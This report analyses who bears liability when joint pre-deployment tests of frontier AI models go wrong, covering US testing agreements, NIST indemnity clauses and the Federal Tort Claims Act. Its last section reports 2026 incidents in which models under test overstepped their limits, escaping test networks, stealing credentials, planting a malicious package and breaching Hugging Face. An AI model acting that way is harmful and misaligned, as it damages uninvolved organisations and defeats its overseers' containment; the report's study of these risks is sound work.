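# Liability and indemnification for joint pre-deployment testing of frontier AI models

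## Who takes part in joint tests, and what losses can follow

A pre-deployment test examines an AI model's capabilities or safeguards before the model's public release. Testers may measure how well the model breaks into computer networks, or how much it would help a novice make a dangerous chemical. They may also try to get past the filters and refusals that its developer has built in. This report covers tests of "frontier" models, the most capable of their time. Developers run many such tests alone. In a joint test, the developer lets a government body or an outside organization examine the model too, often in a version without the usual safeguards, because testers learn little about what a model can do when it refuses their requests. A version without safeguards can do more damage if the parties lose control of it, and they then have to settle who is liable, meaning who has a legal duty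 to pay for the harm.

### The participants

The developer is the company that built the model under test, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. A government institute is a state body that tests models. In the United States this is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though the older name is still more familiar. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), CAISI has $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI also tests models before release. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues note in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that it also depends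 on developers' consent.

An evaluator is a private company or non-profit outside the developer that tests the model. Late in 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the evaluation, they may receive intermediate versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. More such arrangements are likely, since six companies that signed a voluntary White House accord on AI have agreed to hire an external auditor of model safety by December 31, 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Evaluators also work with the government. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale AI built a 600-question chemistry benchmark in partnership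 with CAISI and ran roughly 30 frontier models on it.

A joint test also needs a host to run the computers and network it uses. The host may be the developer, the institute, the evaluator or a cloud company that has no other part in the test. In October 2026, CAISI and two security agencies published voluntary practices for testing AI agents, which are models set up to take actions on a computer by themselves. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, these include a strict list of permitted network connections and a monitored gateway for any traffic that must pass. If something escaped because the host left that gateway open, a court would probably examine the host's conduct first.

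These participants differ in legal status, which determines what each may sign and whether anyone can sue it. A company can promise to cover another party's losses, but it can go bankrupt. A non-profit can make the same promise but has much less money to pay for it. A government agency can make only the promises the law allows, and under sovereign immunity an injured party can sue the state only where the state has consented or a statute allows the suit.

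### The American arrangements

The United States has two channels for government testing, the older of which runs through CAISI. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover evaluation before and after release, as well as other research. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and developers frequently supplied models with "reduced or removed safeguards". Experts from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. A test can therefore involve several government bodies, and an outsider who sues over a classified test may struggle to get the evidence.

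CAISI also renegotiated its 2024 arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic. A spokesperson told Axios that these were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs" (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). A memorandum of understanding (MOU) often records intentions without creating legally enforceable duties, though this depends on its wording rather than its title. A promise to pay for someone else's loss is worth little if no court will enforce it. NIST's announcement gives no liability terms for any of the five companies. NIST's consortium agreement, a related contract that is public, requires participants to cover the government's losses.

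President Trump created the newer channel on June 2, 2026 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). He gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to design a voluntary framework, with NIST only consulting. Under section 3(b), a developer can ask the government whether its model is a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides this based on classified tests of cyber capability. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which it can help the government choose. This limited release may come well before the public one. Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 can be read as authorizing mandatory licensing.

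The order contains no clause on liability, indemnity or insurance. It requires "appropriate" protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, which would help prevent a leak but do not settle who pays after one. Two general provisions make recovery from the government less certain. Section 5(c) says the order creates no right enforceable against the United States, so a developer whose model leaked through an agency's carelessness would have to sue under a contract or a statute. Section 5(b) makes everything subject to available appropriations, and the order provides no money for compensation.

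The details might be in the framework, which the public has not seen. A White House official said it "was complete by the deadline", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The next day, officials told a handful of firms that they would not publish it. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reported that some in the industry worried that firms left out of the briefing might not take part because they knew too little about the terms. In Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), a non-profit then sued under the Freedom of Information Act for the text, the participants, the legal authority and the terms of participation.

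On October 30 the government refused to release any of its records on the AI testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The details come from Bot Mutiny, a smaller site that worked from the government's letter and its index of the records. Its *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the 30 withheld records total 60 pages. One is a seven-page document dated July 31, 2026 and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". Only people who have read that document know whether it assigns liability.

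According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), companies heard that the framework covers closed-source models and that they should submit versions as close to launch-ready as possible. Such versions probably have their safeguards in place, which would make this review less hazardous to outsiders than CAISI's tests of models without safeguards. The developer's secrets would be just as exposed.

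### Five kinds of loss

A joint test can harm outsiders, leak the developer's secrets, or cause injury or damage among the participants. A report on the test can also cause someone to lose business, and the testers' findings can create legal trouble. One accident can cause several of these losses, but it helps to separate them because they fall on different people and need different remedies.

An outsider is a person or organization that is harmed by a test but has no contract with those who ran it. Typically, an agent gets out of its test network and damages someone's systems. In July 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models under test had broken into other organizations' systems, according to The Standard's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*. Losses may include repairs, lost business and the consequences of stolen data. Nobody can set an upper limit on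 them beforehand, because the agent may reach one company or software that thousands depend on.

The most valuable thing a developer can lose in a leak is the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who has them can run the model without paying and remove its safeguards. Training methods and source code are also trade secrets. Storing copies in more places increases the risk of theft, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that sensitive model details collected in federal systems could attract malicious actors. The law firm Ropes & Gray advises developers to examine the terms of the 30-day window carefully before opting in, though some developers may not have seen those terms.

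Some losses fall on the participants themselves. An agent might wipe the evaluator's servers, or a laboratory worker might be burned while checking a model's chemistry instructions. The property damage falls on parties to the contracts, who can agree in advance how to handle it, but an injured worker who never signed may have her own claims.

An evaluator that wrongly rates a model as dangerous may cause commercial loss by delaying its release and driving customers to a competitor. If it wrongly rates the model as safe, a customer who relied on the rating may bring a claim against the evaluator. A correct but unfavorable report can cost the developer just as much, though the developer then has much weaker grounds for complaint. The Associated Press reports that CAISI has stopped publishing its research, which removes some of this risk, but a confidential finding can still delay a release.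 Ropes & Gray observe that under the executive order's classified tests, a developer may not know in advance whether its model meets the threshold. The developer would also struggle to dispute a result without access to the criteria.

Legal trouble arises when test findings serve as evidence. If testers warn a developer that its agent tends to break out of its network, and the developer releases it anyway, anyone the agent later harms will ask the court for that report, which will make the developer look careless. Ropes & Gray raises this worry about subpoenas when discussing the order's clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, and it applies equally to test reports. The firm also points to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against unauthorized computer access, which the president told prosecutors to prioritize where AI is involved. State authorities can also act.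 California has sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general spoke of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro.

Fear of liability can push a developer away from joint tests or towards them, depending on what happens to the findings. A developer might decide that it is safer not to look for problems. But Ropes & Gray also expect voluntary frameworks with many members to become the standard by which others judge a company's care, and a developer that refused testing would then have to explain why.

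### An invented accident

The rules are easier to compare when applied to the same event. Suppose a developer supplies a new model with its safeguards removed. A government institute designs the cyber tasks and approves the test plan. An evaluator runs the test on its own network and mistakenly leaves one outgoing connection open. The model, working as an agent, finds the connection, enters the systems of a company that has never heard of the test, and destroys equipment and data there. The company loses $100 million in a small version of this case and $2 billion in a large one. The evaluator's insurance and assets total $15 million.

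That $15 million pays 15 percent of the small loss, leaving $85 million unpaid, and less than 1 percent of the large loss. If the institute had a budget like CAISI's $10 million a year, it could not cover the rest itself, so any substantial government contribution would have to come from other public funds. All three participants contributed to the accident, and a lawyer for the outsider would name all three in a lawsuit. The example assumes that the whole sum counts as damage in law, but many real courts refuse negligence claims for purely financial losses.

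### What a contract can and cannot do

The outsider may have a claim under either of two legal rules. Under negligence, a party pays if its failure to take reasonable care caused the harm. The evaluator's open connection is an obvious candidate for such a failure. Under strict liability, a party pays even if it was careful, as a demolition company may have to when a properly planned blast cracks a neighbor's wall. Courts have not settled whether testing a model without safeguards belongs in the same class as blasting. If it does, the outsider would not need to prove who was careless.

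Participants then have four common tools for dividing a loss among themselves:

- An indemnity is a promise by one party to pay losses or claims that fall on another. If the developer indemnifies the evaluator and the outsider wins $100 million from the evaluator, the developer must provide the money.
- A liability cap limits what a party must pay. With a contractual cap of $5 million, an evaluator that leaks the developer's weights owes the developer $5 million, however much the weights were worth.
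- In a cross-waiver each participant bears its own losses and gives up claims against the others. If the agent also wipes the institute's servers, the institute replaces them at its own expense.
- Insurance moves a loss to a company that takes a premium for carrying it, up to a limit and subject to exclusions. A $10 million policy pays at most $10 million of the outsider's loss, and possibly nothing if the insurer has excluded autonomous agents.

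None of these takes away the outsider's right to sue, because a contract binds only those who agree to it. The outsider's claim rests on the general law of negligence or strict liability, which applies whatever the participants have promised one another. Similarly, a cap in their contract limits what the evaluator owes the developer, but not what it owes the company whose systems the agent destroyed.

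The contract does change who bears the loss. Suppose the evaluator has promised to indemnify the developer, and the outsider sues the developer and wins the full $100 million. The developer pays, then seeks repayment from the evaluator, but collects only $15 million before the evaluator is bankrupt. The developer is left $85 million short. The contract assigned the whole loss to the evaluator, but an indemnity covers a loss only up to the amount that whoever gave it can pay.

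If the developer instead indemnifies the evaluator, the evaluator stays solvent as long as the developer can pay. The outsider may also benefit, because the developer's money now backs the evaluator's debt. If there is no indemnity, the result depends on where the outsider sues. Some American states let an injured party collect everything from any one of several wrongdoers, so the developer would have to cover the evaluator's shortfall. Others limit each wrongdoer to its own share, so the outsider bears whatever the evaluator cannot pay. Unless the outsider agrees to give up its claim, only a rule of law, such as a statute or sovereign immunity, can remove the claim or direct it to a fund or a single party.

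## The NIST consortium agreement: participants indemnify the government

A cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) is a contract under which a US federal laboratory and an outside party do research together. The laboratory may contribute staff, equipment and other resources, but the CRADA statute does not let it pay a non-federal partner. NIST used a CRADA for its AI Safety Institute Consortium, which works on ways to measure AI systems. The consortium's template contract, dated December 2023, is one of the few public documents that show how the US government divides liability with the organizations that help it study AI.

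### The liability clauses

Under clause 7.2, the participant indemnifies the US government, except for the government's own gross negligence or wrongful acts. Gross negligence is carelessness far beyond an ordinary mistake. Forgetting to close one network connection would probably be ordinary negligence, while ignoring a week of alarms about the open connection might be gross negligence. The government does not indemnify the participants in return.

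Other clauses also reduce what a participant could recover. Clause 7.3 disclaims warranties, or promises that something works or suits a purpose. If a shared test tool fails to contain an agent and a participant's servers are damaged as a result, the participant cannot argue that anyone guaranteed the tool. Clause 3.4 disclaims responsibility for contractors, whom testing bodies often hire to build and run test environments.

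Clause 7.8 excludes consequential damages, which are losses that follow indirectly from a breach, such as lost profits. This would matter most to a developer whose model weights leaked. The cost of investigating the leak might count as a direct loss, but the sales lost to whoever obtained the weights would be far larger and would probably count as consequential.

Many organizations joined the consortium despite the indemnity. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023) mention over 600 letters of interest, and NIST puts the membership at more than 280 organizations. According to the trade outlet MeriTalk, they include Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. But much of the consortium's work is drafting standards and comparing measurement methods, which is unlikely to cause a large loss. The same organizations might refuse to agree to clause 7.2 for a test of an unreleased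 model without safeguards.

### Who may sign

The CRADA statute allows agreements with companies, non-profits, universities, state and local governments, and other federal agencies. Individuals cannot join the consortium, and a member organization must name everyone who works on its behalf, including informal helpers, according to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*. An independent researcher therefore needs an organization to sign for her, and that organization gives the indemnity.

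Under clause 2.2, NIST may use a separate agreement to admit an organization that the law bars from signing a CRADA, and that agreement need not contain clause 7.2. Clause 2.2 also deals with foreign governments. A foreign body such as Britain's AISI has its own state's immunity and spending rules, so an American standard form would suit it poorly.

Appendix B exempts federal agencies from the indemnity. An agency that promised to cover another agency's losses without limit would be committing money Congress had not given it. State universities and local governments often face similar restrictions under state law, but Appendix B does not exempt them. A state university that cannot legally give an open-ended indemnity would have to ask NIST for different wording or a separate agreement.

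The legal status of testers can be complicated, because a developer could negotiate with the Commerce Department and then have its model tested by an Energy Department contractor. Under the U.S. Department of Energy's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2024) with the Commerce Department, Commerce leads negotiations with AI companies for access to their models, on behalf of both departments. The Energy Department leads tests for nuclear and radiological threats, including classified tests, and its laboratory staff join the consortium under a separate agreement. Private contractors operate all but one of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories, so most of the people running such a test would not be federal employees.

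### Tests the template does not cover

Clause 4.6 leaves national-security testing of specific models to separate agreements, so the template largely does not cover tests of whether an unreleased model can attack networks or help build weapons. The template shows what NIST asked of its research partners in 2023, and perhaps where its lawyers would start when drafting other contracts, but it does not establish who pays if a CAISI test goes wrong.

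The texts of CAISI's agreements with developers, including its memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI, do not appear to be public. The lawsuit over the White House's testing framework is unlikely to reveal them. According to Bot Mutiny, the non-profit that sued narrowed its request to the framework, its legal authority, its trusted partners and the terms of a vulnerability clearinghouse. The government's refusal covered four offices, none of them NIST.

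The memorandum between the two departments suggests what such a document may contain. It creates no legally binding obligations, commits no funds, and has each side bear its own costs. If the developers' memoranda follow this pattern, they contain no enforceable indemnity in either direction, and the general law determines who pays. This is only a guess, because two departments of the same government have less reason to protect themselves from each other than a company and a government do.

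NIST may also have changed the template since then. On May 29, 2026, it relaunched the consortium as the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium, and it requires new members to sign a CRADA and existing members to sign an amendment. By late July it had sent draft amendments to all original members with active agreements. In its answers to members' questions, NIST quotes the new wording on public statements but does not mention indemnity. Under that wording, a member may describe its role only in a set text, which includes the sentence "NIST does not evaluate commercial products under this Consortium". This again suggests that tests of particular commercial models belong elsewhere.

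In October 2026, NIST was offering the current template to qualifying applicants. No public copy is available, so outsiders cannot check whether it still contains clause 7.2. NIST may have revised other terms, but the evidence is slight. Clause 3.5 of the 2023 template set a $1,000 fee, whereas PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026) describes membership as free. However, the article only summarizes the official notice, and dropping the fee would reveal little about the indemnity. The article also reports that NIST may set up separate groups for national-security research, with extra security requirements to be decided later.

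### Why the government promises nothing in return

The main obstacle is the Anti-Deficiency Act, which forbids federal employees to spend or promise more money than Congress has appropriated, or to promise money before Congress has appropriated it, unless a law authorizes them to. Knowingly and willfully violating the Act is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison.

The Antideficiency Act protects Congress's constitutional control over public money. In the nineteenth century, agencies would sometimes spend their whole budget early and sign contracts for more, so Congress had to either provide the money or let the government break its contracts. An unlimited indemnity creates the same problem, because nobody knows what it will cost until an accident happens. If CAISI promised to cover all of an evaluator's liability to outsiders, it might pay nothing for years and then owe $2 billion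 on a yearly budget of $10 million.

In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), two companies that had made Agent Orange for the military sought reimbursement from the government for the cost of defending and settling veterans' claims. They argued that the government had implicitly promised to reimburse them when it ordered the herbicide. The Supreme Court disagreed, partly because the Anti-Deficiency Act would ordinarily have barred officials from making that promise explicitly. An evaluator therefore cannot rely on an official's informal assurance that the government will cover any claims.

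The rule applies even to routine software terms. In 2012, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised the Commerce Department that an employee with authority to make contracts violates the Act by accepting online terms with an unlimited indemnity. Many software companies' standard terms include such a clause. If a developer offered CAISI access to a model on those terms, the agency would have to get the clause removed before accepting.

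The government can lawfully promise indemnity in two ways. An agency can agree to pay up to a fixed maximum, provided it has authority for the expense and money available to cover it. If CAISI set aside its entire $10 million budget, it could pay 10 percent of the small loss in the invented accident or 0.5 percent of the large one, with nothing left for testing. Alternatively, Congress can authorize an indemnity by statute, as it has for nuclear power and some defense contracts. As of May 2026, Congress had not given CAISI a permanent legal basis, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

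The Anti-Deficiency Act prevents NIST from indemnifying participants without limit, but it does not require participants to indemnify NIST. NIST could have left out both indemnities, as it did in its *Data Transfer Agreement* for Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), another program, in which companies submit chatbots for evaluation. Clause 13 of that agreement refers questions about NIST's liability to the Anti-Deficiency Act, the Federal Tort Claims Act and other federal law. Clause 5 keeps NIST responsible for its duties under the agreement when it delegates them to contractors.

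NIST may have left the indemnity out of ARIA because the work is less dangerous. The ARIA chatbots answer questions about television plots, meals and travel, and they stay on their developers' own servers, so the tests can hardly cause a large loss. But the indemnity may have little to do with the hazards of AI. NIST's CRADA for a food-testing consortium opens in nearly the same words as the AI template, so NIST may have reused a standard form. A developer that objects to clause 7.2 can cite ARIA as an example of NIST testing models without it.

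### When an outsider can sue the government

Congress partly waived the sovereign immunity that would otherwise protect the government from the outsider's claim when it passed the Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA) in 1946. The act allows people to sue the United States for injuries and property damage caused by the negligent or wrongful conduct of federal employees at work. The employees themselves are normally immune.

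Before suing, an outsider must file an administrative claim with the responsible agency within two years, stating the exact sum it wants. The agency then has six months to respond. If the agency refuses the claim in writing, the outsider has six months from that refusal to sue in a federal district court. If the agency does not respond in time, the outsider may treat the silence as a refusal. A judge hears the case without a jury and cannot award punitive damages. The award usually cannot exceed the sum in the original claim, so an outsider that files before it knows the full extent of the damage risks asking for too little.

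The judge then applies the private-person standard, under which the government is liable if a private person who had done the same thing would be liable under the law of the place where the employee acted. That law includes the place's rules for choosing between different states' laws, so a mistake at NIST's Maryland campus might fall under Texas law if the damaged servers were in Texas. If the outsider wins, the money comes from the Judgment Fund, a standing appropriation with no overall ceiling, rather than from the agency's budget. CAISI's small budget therefore would not limit the award.

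The government is a less reliable defendant than this suggests, because the FTCA has many exceptions and several of them fit AI testing closely. The most important exception covers discretionary functions, meaning decisions that involve judgment about public policy. In *Dalehite v. United States* (1953), the Supreme Court used it to reject claims over an explosion in Texas City that killed more than 500 people. The explosion involved ships carrying fertilizer made under a federal program, and the Court treated decisions about how to make, package and ship the fertilizer as planning decisions. Congress later compensated victims through a special statute.

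Under the Court's test in *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), a judge first asks whether the employee had a choice. In that case, the family of a baby who caught polio from an oral vaccine alleged that officials had licensed the vaccine without receiving test data that the rules required. The Court let this claim proceed because officials have no discretion to ignore a binding rule. If the employee did have a choice, the government is protected only if policy considerations can guide that kind of choice.

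The government would probably be protected from suits over a decision to test a model without safeguards or let it use the internet, since officials have to weigh what they could learn against the danger. It would not be protected if an employee left a connection open when a binding rule required it to be closed. Without such a rule, the government could argue that leaving the connection open was a policy choice, though a court may well see it as carelessness. Agencies therefore have a reason to avoid binding rules for test networks, which would make accidents less likely but make it easier to sue over those that still happened. CAISI's published network practices are voluntary, so an outsider could not rely on them alone to show that an employee had no choice.

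The FTCA also leaves a gap for contractors. It covers employees, and courts generally do not count a contractor's staff as employees unless the government supervises their daily work. If a company hired by NIST left the connection open, the outsider would normally have to sue that company. The same applies to the contractors who run most of the Energy Department's laboratories.

The government also keeps its immunity for misrepresentation, including negligent misstatements. In *United States v. Neustadt* (1961), the Court rejected a claim by a couple who had overpaid for a house after relying on a negligent federal appraisal. A customer who bought a model because a government institute had wrongly found it safe would probably lose for the same reason. A developer that lost sales because an institute had wrongly found its model unsafe would face this exception and possibly others, since the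 FTCA also excludes claims for libel and interference with contracts.

The FTCA also excludes claims that arise in a foreign country. The Supreme Court held in *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004) that this exclusion covers any injury suffered abroad, even if the mistake behind it was made in the United States. If an agent escaped from a test in Maryland and damaged servers in Virginia and Germany, the owner of the server in Virginia could bring a claim under the FTCA, but the owner of the server in Germany could not.

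Finally, the FTCA does not allow strict liability. In *Laird v. Nelms* (1972), a sonic boom from military aircraft had damaged a house in North Carolina. The Court held that the owners could not recover without showing negligence, however dangerous the activity was. If courts applied strict liability to testing unsafeguarded models, as they do to blasting, a developer or an evaluator might have to pay for an accident that involved no negligence, while the government's institute would owe nothing for its part in the same test.

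A developer can also sue under the FTCA. In *Jerome Stevens Pharmaceuticals v. FDA* (2005), a federal appeals court allowed a drug company to sue over the agency's alleged posting of the company's trade secrets on a website. The discretionary function exception did not apply because the law forbade the disclosure, leaving officials no choice. A developer whose weights leaked through a federal employee might make the same argument. The government would reply that the developer had waived claims for most of its loss in clause 7.8, and a court would have to decide whether that clause covers tort claims or only claims for breach of contract.

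### The accident under clause 7.2

Clause 4.6 would probably prevent the hypothetical accident from arising in the consortium. But suppose the developer and the evaluator both signed a separate testing agreement that copied clause 7.2.

In the first version, the evaluator's staff leave the connection open and the outsider loses $100 million. The outsider's claim against the government is weak because no federal employee made the mistake and the institute's approval of the test plan was probably a discretionary function. If that claim fails, the indemnity covers little beyond the government's own losses. Suppose these come to $2 million for damaged servers and, if the clause extends to them, lawyers' fees. The evaluator has only $15 million. If the government collects first, the indemnity makes the outsider slightly worse off, leaving it $13 million from the evaluator and an $87 million shortfall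 unless the developer is also liable.

It is less clear whether the government could demand its $2 million from the developer, whose staff did nothing wrong. If each participant must cover only the losses it caused, the developer owes nothing. If the promise extends to any loss connected with the joint work, the government can seek the money from whichever signatory has more, usually the developer.

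In the second version, the evaluator's staff make no mistakes. A federal employee configuring the network for the test overlooks a binding rule and leaves the connection open. The outsider files its claim, sues under the FTCA and wins $100 million from the Judgment Fund. Unlike in the first version, it is paid in full, because the Treasury covers the careless party's liability. The government then invokes clause 7.2.

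Whether the government is reimbursed depends on what "wrongful acts" means. The clause excepts gross negligence, but this was ordinary negligence. If "wrongful acts" includes ordinary negligence, the participants owe nothing and the public bears the loss. But the word "gross" would then be pointless, because the exception would cover every negligent act. The FTCA uses the phrase "negligent or wrongful act", which suggests that the two words mean different things. If "wrongful acts" excludes ordinary negligence, the participants must reimburse the government for its own employee's carelessness.

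In response, the participants would cite *United States v. Seckinger* (1970). A plumbing contractor's worker was injured at a Marine base where the government had carelessly left an electrical wire live. The worker recovered damages from the government under the FTCA, and the government sought the money from the contractor under their contract. The Supreme Court held that courts should not read a contract to make a contractor pay for the government's own negligence unless the parties clearly intended it. Because the government had drafted the unclear wording, the Court read it against the government and made the contractor pay only for its own share of the fault. Clause 7.2 is somewhat clearer, since its exception for gross negligence implies that it covers ordinary negligence. A court might still find that implication too indirect to make participants pay $100 million.

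If the government's reading prevails, the evaluator pays its $15 million and goes bankrupt because of someone else's mistake. The public bears the other $85 million, unless the developer's promise covers it. In the large accident, only the developer's promise would be worth much. The developer might argue, to reduce its bill, that the outsider's lost business is a consequential loss, which clause 7.8 excludes. Courts disagree on whether such exclusions apply to sums paid to third parties under an indemnity.

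The indemnity could also cost the developer money even if the outsider never sued the government. Suppose the developer and the government were each partly at fault, and the outsider collected the whole $100 million from the developer. Since *United States v. Yellow Cab* (1951), a defendant in this position has been able to use the FTCA to make the government pay its share, where state law allows such claims between wrongdoers. If that share were half, the developer would recover $50 million, but on the broad reading of clause 7.2, the government could then demand it back.

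## The breaches during Irregular's tests in 2026

In 2026, AI models under test broke into real companies' systems through networks set up by an outside evaluator, Irregular, a private security company that builds test environments for AI developers. The breaches resembled the hypothetical accident, but the known damage was far below $100 million. Because no government body ran these tests, sovereign immunity would not block claims by third parties. Those claims would depend on ordinary liability law and anti-hacking statutes.

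### What happened

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which the company's Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of those runs, a model got from Irregular's test environment into the production systems that three organizations use to run their business. The model's task was to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic also told the model in its prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access. But the connection was open because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding with Irregular, and neither company noticed. The models ran without the filters and monitoring that Anthropic applies to its released models.

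In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that happened to share a name with the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry. The package stayed there for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One of these belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's network. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real. Anthropic notified Irregular and the three organizations on July 27. The two organizations it had reached by July 30 had not noticed the break-ins.

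Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in a set of transcripts that its first search had missed. The incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and brought the total to seven runs, all in environments that the same partner had built. A wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe.

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models themselves. After a fuller study, it concluded instead that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. This revision could shift liability from whoever set up and checked the network to the company that trained the models.

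Google has also disclosed unauthorized access during a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*. If several developers use the same evaluator, one faulty setup can cause accidents in all their tests. The evaluator's insurance and assets would then have to cover all the resulting claims.

Unlike the breaches during Irregular's tests, the breach of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, happened during a test that OpenAI was running itself. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), an alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr, dates the models' escape from their test environment to July 9, when they found a flaw in the software that linked it to the outside. Hugging Face's investigators recovered records of about 17,600 actions from the following days, according to IBTimes UK's *California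 Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. They said the only customer content the models had reached was five datasets related to the test.

OpenAI has no outside evaluator to share the blame with, but its models used a previously unknown flaw, whereas Claude used an open connection that someone could have found by checking.

### Negligence

An outsider who sues for negligence must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and as a result caused a kind of harm that the law compensates. In California, where Anthropic has its headquarters, the duty is probably the easiest element to show. A California Assembly committee, analyzing a bill on AI liability, summarized existing law as requiring everyone to avoid injuring other people or their property, even without a contract.

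Whether the defendants took reasonable care depends partly on what they could have foreseen. Testing a model by telling it to break into computers is likely to harm someone if the model can reach the internet. But the defendants could reply that no developer had publicly reported such an accident before July 2026, and that they had reason to think the network was closed. That reply will not work for later tests, because every developer and evaluator now knows of these incidents.

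The case against OpenAI on this point may be stronger. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. If the state proves this, OpenAI could hardly claim surprise, even though the particular software flaw was new.

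OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). That argument may help OpenAI more with public opinion than in a negligence case. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for not equipping them with working radios, although tug owners did not generally do so. A company can therefore be negligent even when it follows the usual practice in its industry. And if every major lab has identified the problem, OpenAI could have foreseen it too.

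Courts also consider how much a precaution would have cost. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand wrote that a party is careless if the burden of a precaution (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L. In Anthropic's first review, about one run in 23,500 reached a real organization. If each of those runs had caused a loss of $100,000, the expected loss would have been about $4,300 per thousand runs. Checking whether a network is connected to the internet may well cost less than that, and one check can cover thousands of runs. If each loss were $100 million, the expected loss would be about $4.3 million per thousand runs, which would justify constant monitoring as well. Nobody knew these rates beforehand, but the network check is cheap enough that a court would not need exact figures.

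It is harder to say whose carelessness it was. Irregular provided the environment with the open connection, so it had the most direct control over the network. Anthropic supplied the models, removed their usual safeguards and wrote that they had no internet access without checking. Anthropic names measures on both sides that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely, including checking every path to the internet beforehand and watching the logs in real time. It says it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". An outsider's lawyer would certainly quote this statement, although it describes an engineering attitude rather than a legal concession.

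If Irregular was an independent contractor, Anthropic would normally not be liable for Irregular's negligence. But many courts make an exception for inherently dangerous work, because a company should not escape responsibility for a hazard by hiring someone else to create it. If running an unsafeguarded hacking model counts as such work, Anthropic might be liable for Irregular's negligence as well as its own.

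Anthropic's later reforms could help an outsider show that Anthropic had some control over the network. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, an outsider cannot prove that a company was negligent by pointing to precautions it adopted after an accident, since companies would otherwise hesitate to adopt them. But a court may admit the same evidence to show who had control, if the defendant disputes that. If Anthropic argued that only Irregular controlled the network, the outsider could point out that Anthropic imposed network rules on its evaluators within about a month.

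The rule against negligence claims for purely financial losses could also bar claims by some outsiders. California's Supreme Court applied it in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019) to businesses that lost income because of a huge gas leak. A company that spent money investigating a break-in and changing its passwords could face the same objection. Destroyed equipment is plainly property damage, but courts disagree about whether destroyed data is. The rule therefore fits the invented accident better than most of the real incidents, in which the models mainly stole credentials and data.

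The defendants could also argue that the outsiders' own carelessness contributed to the breaches. According to Anthropic, Claude got in through basic weaknesses such as poor passwords. The agents that breached Hugging Face exploited two flaws in its own software. In California, a victim's carelessness reduces the award in proportion to the victim's share of the fault. In Maryland and Virginia, it can defeat a negligence claim, so the outcome could depend on where an agent does its damage.

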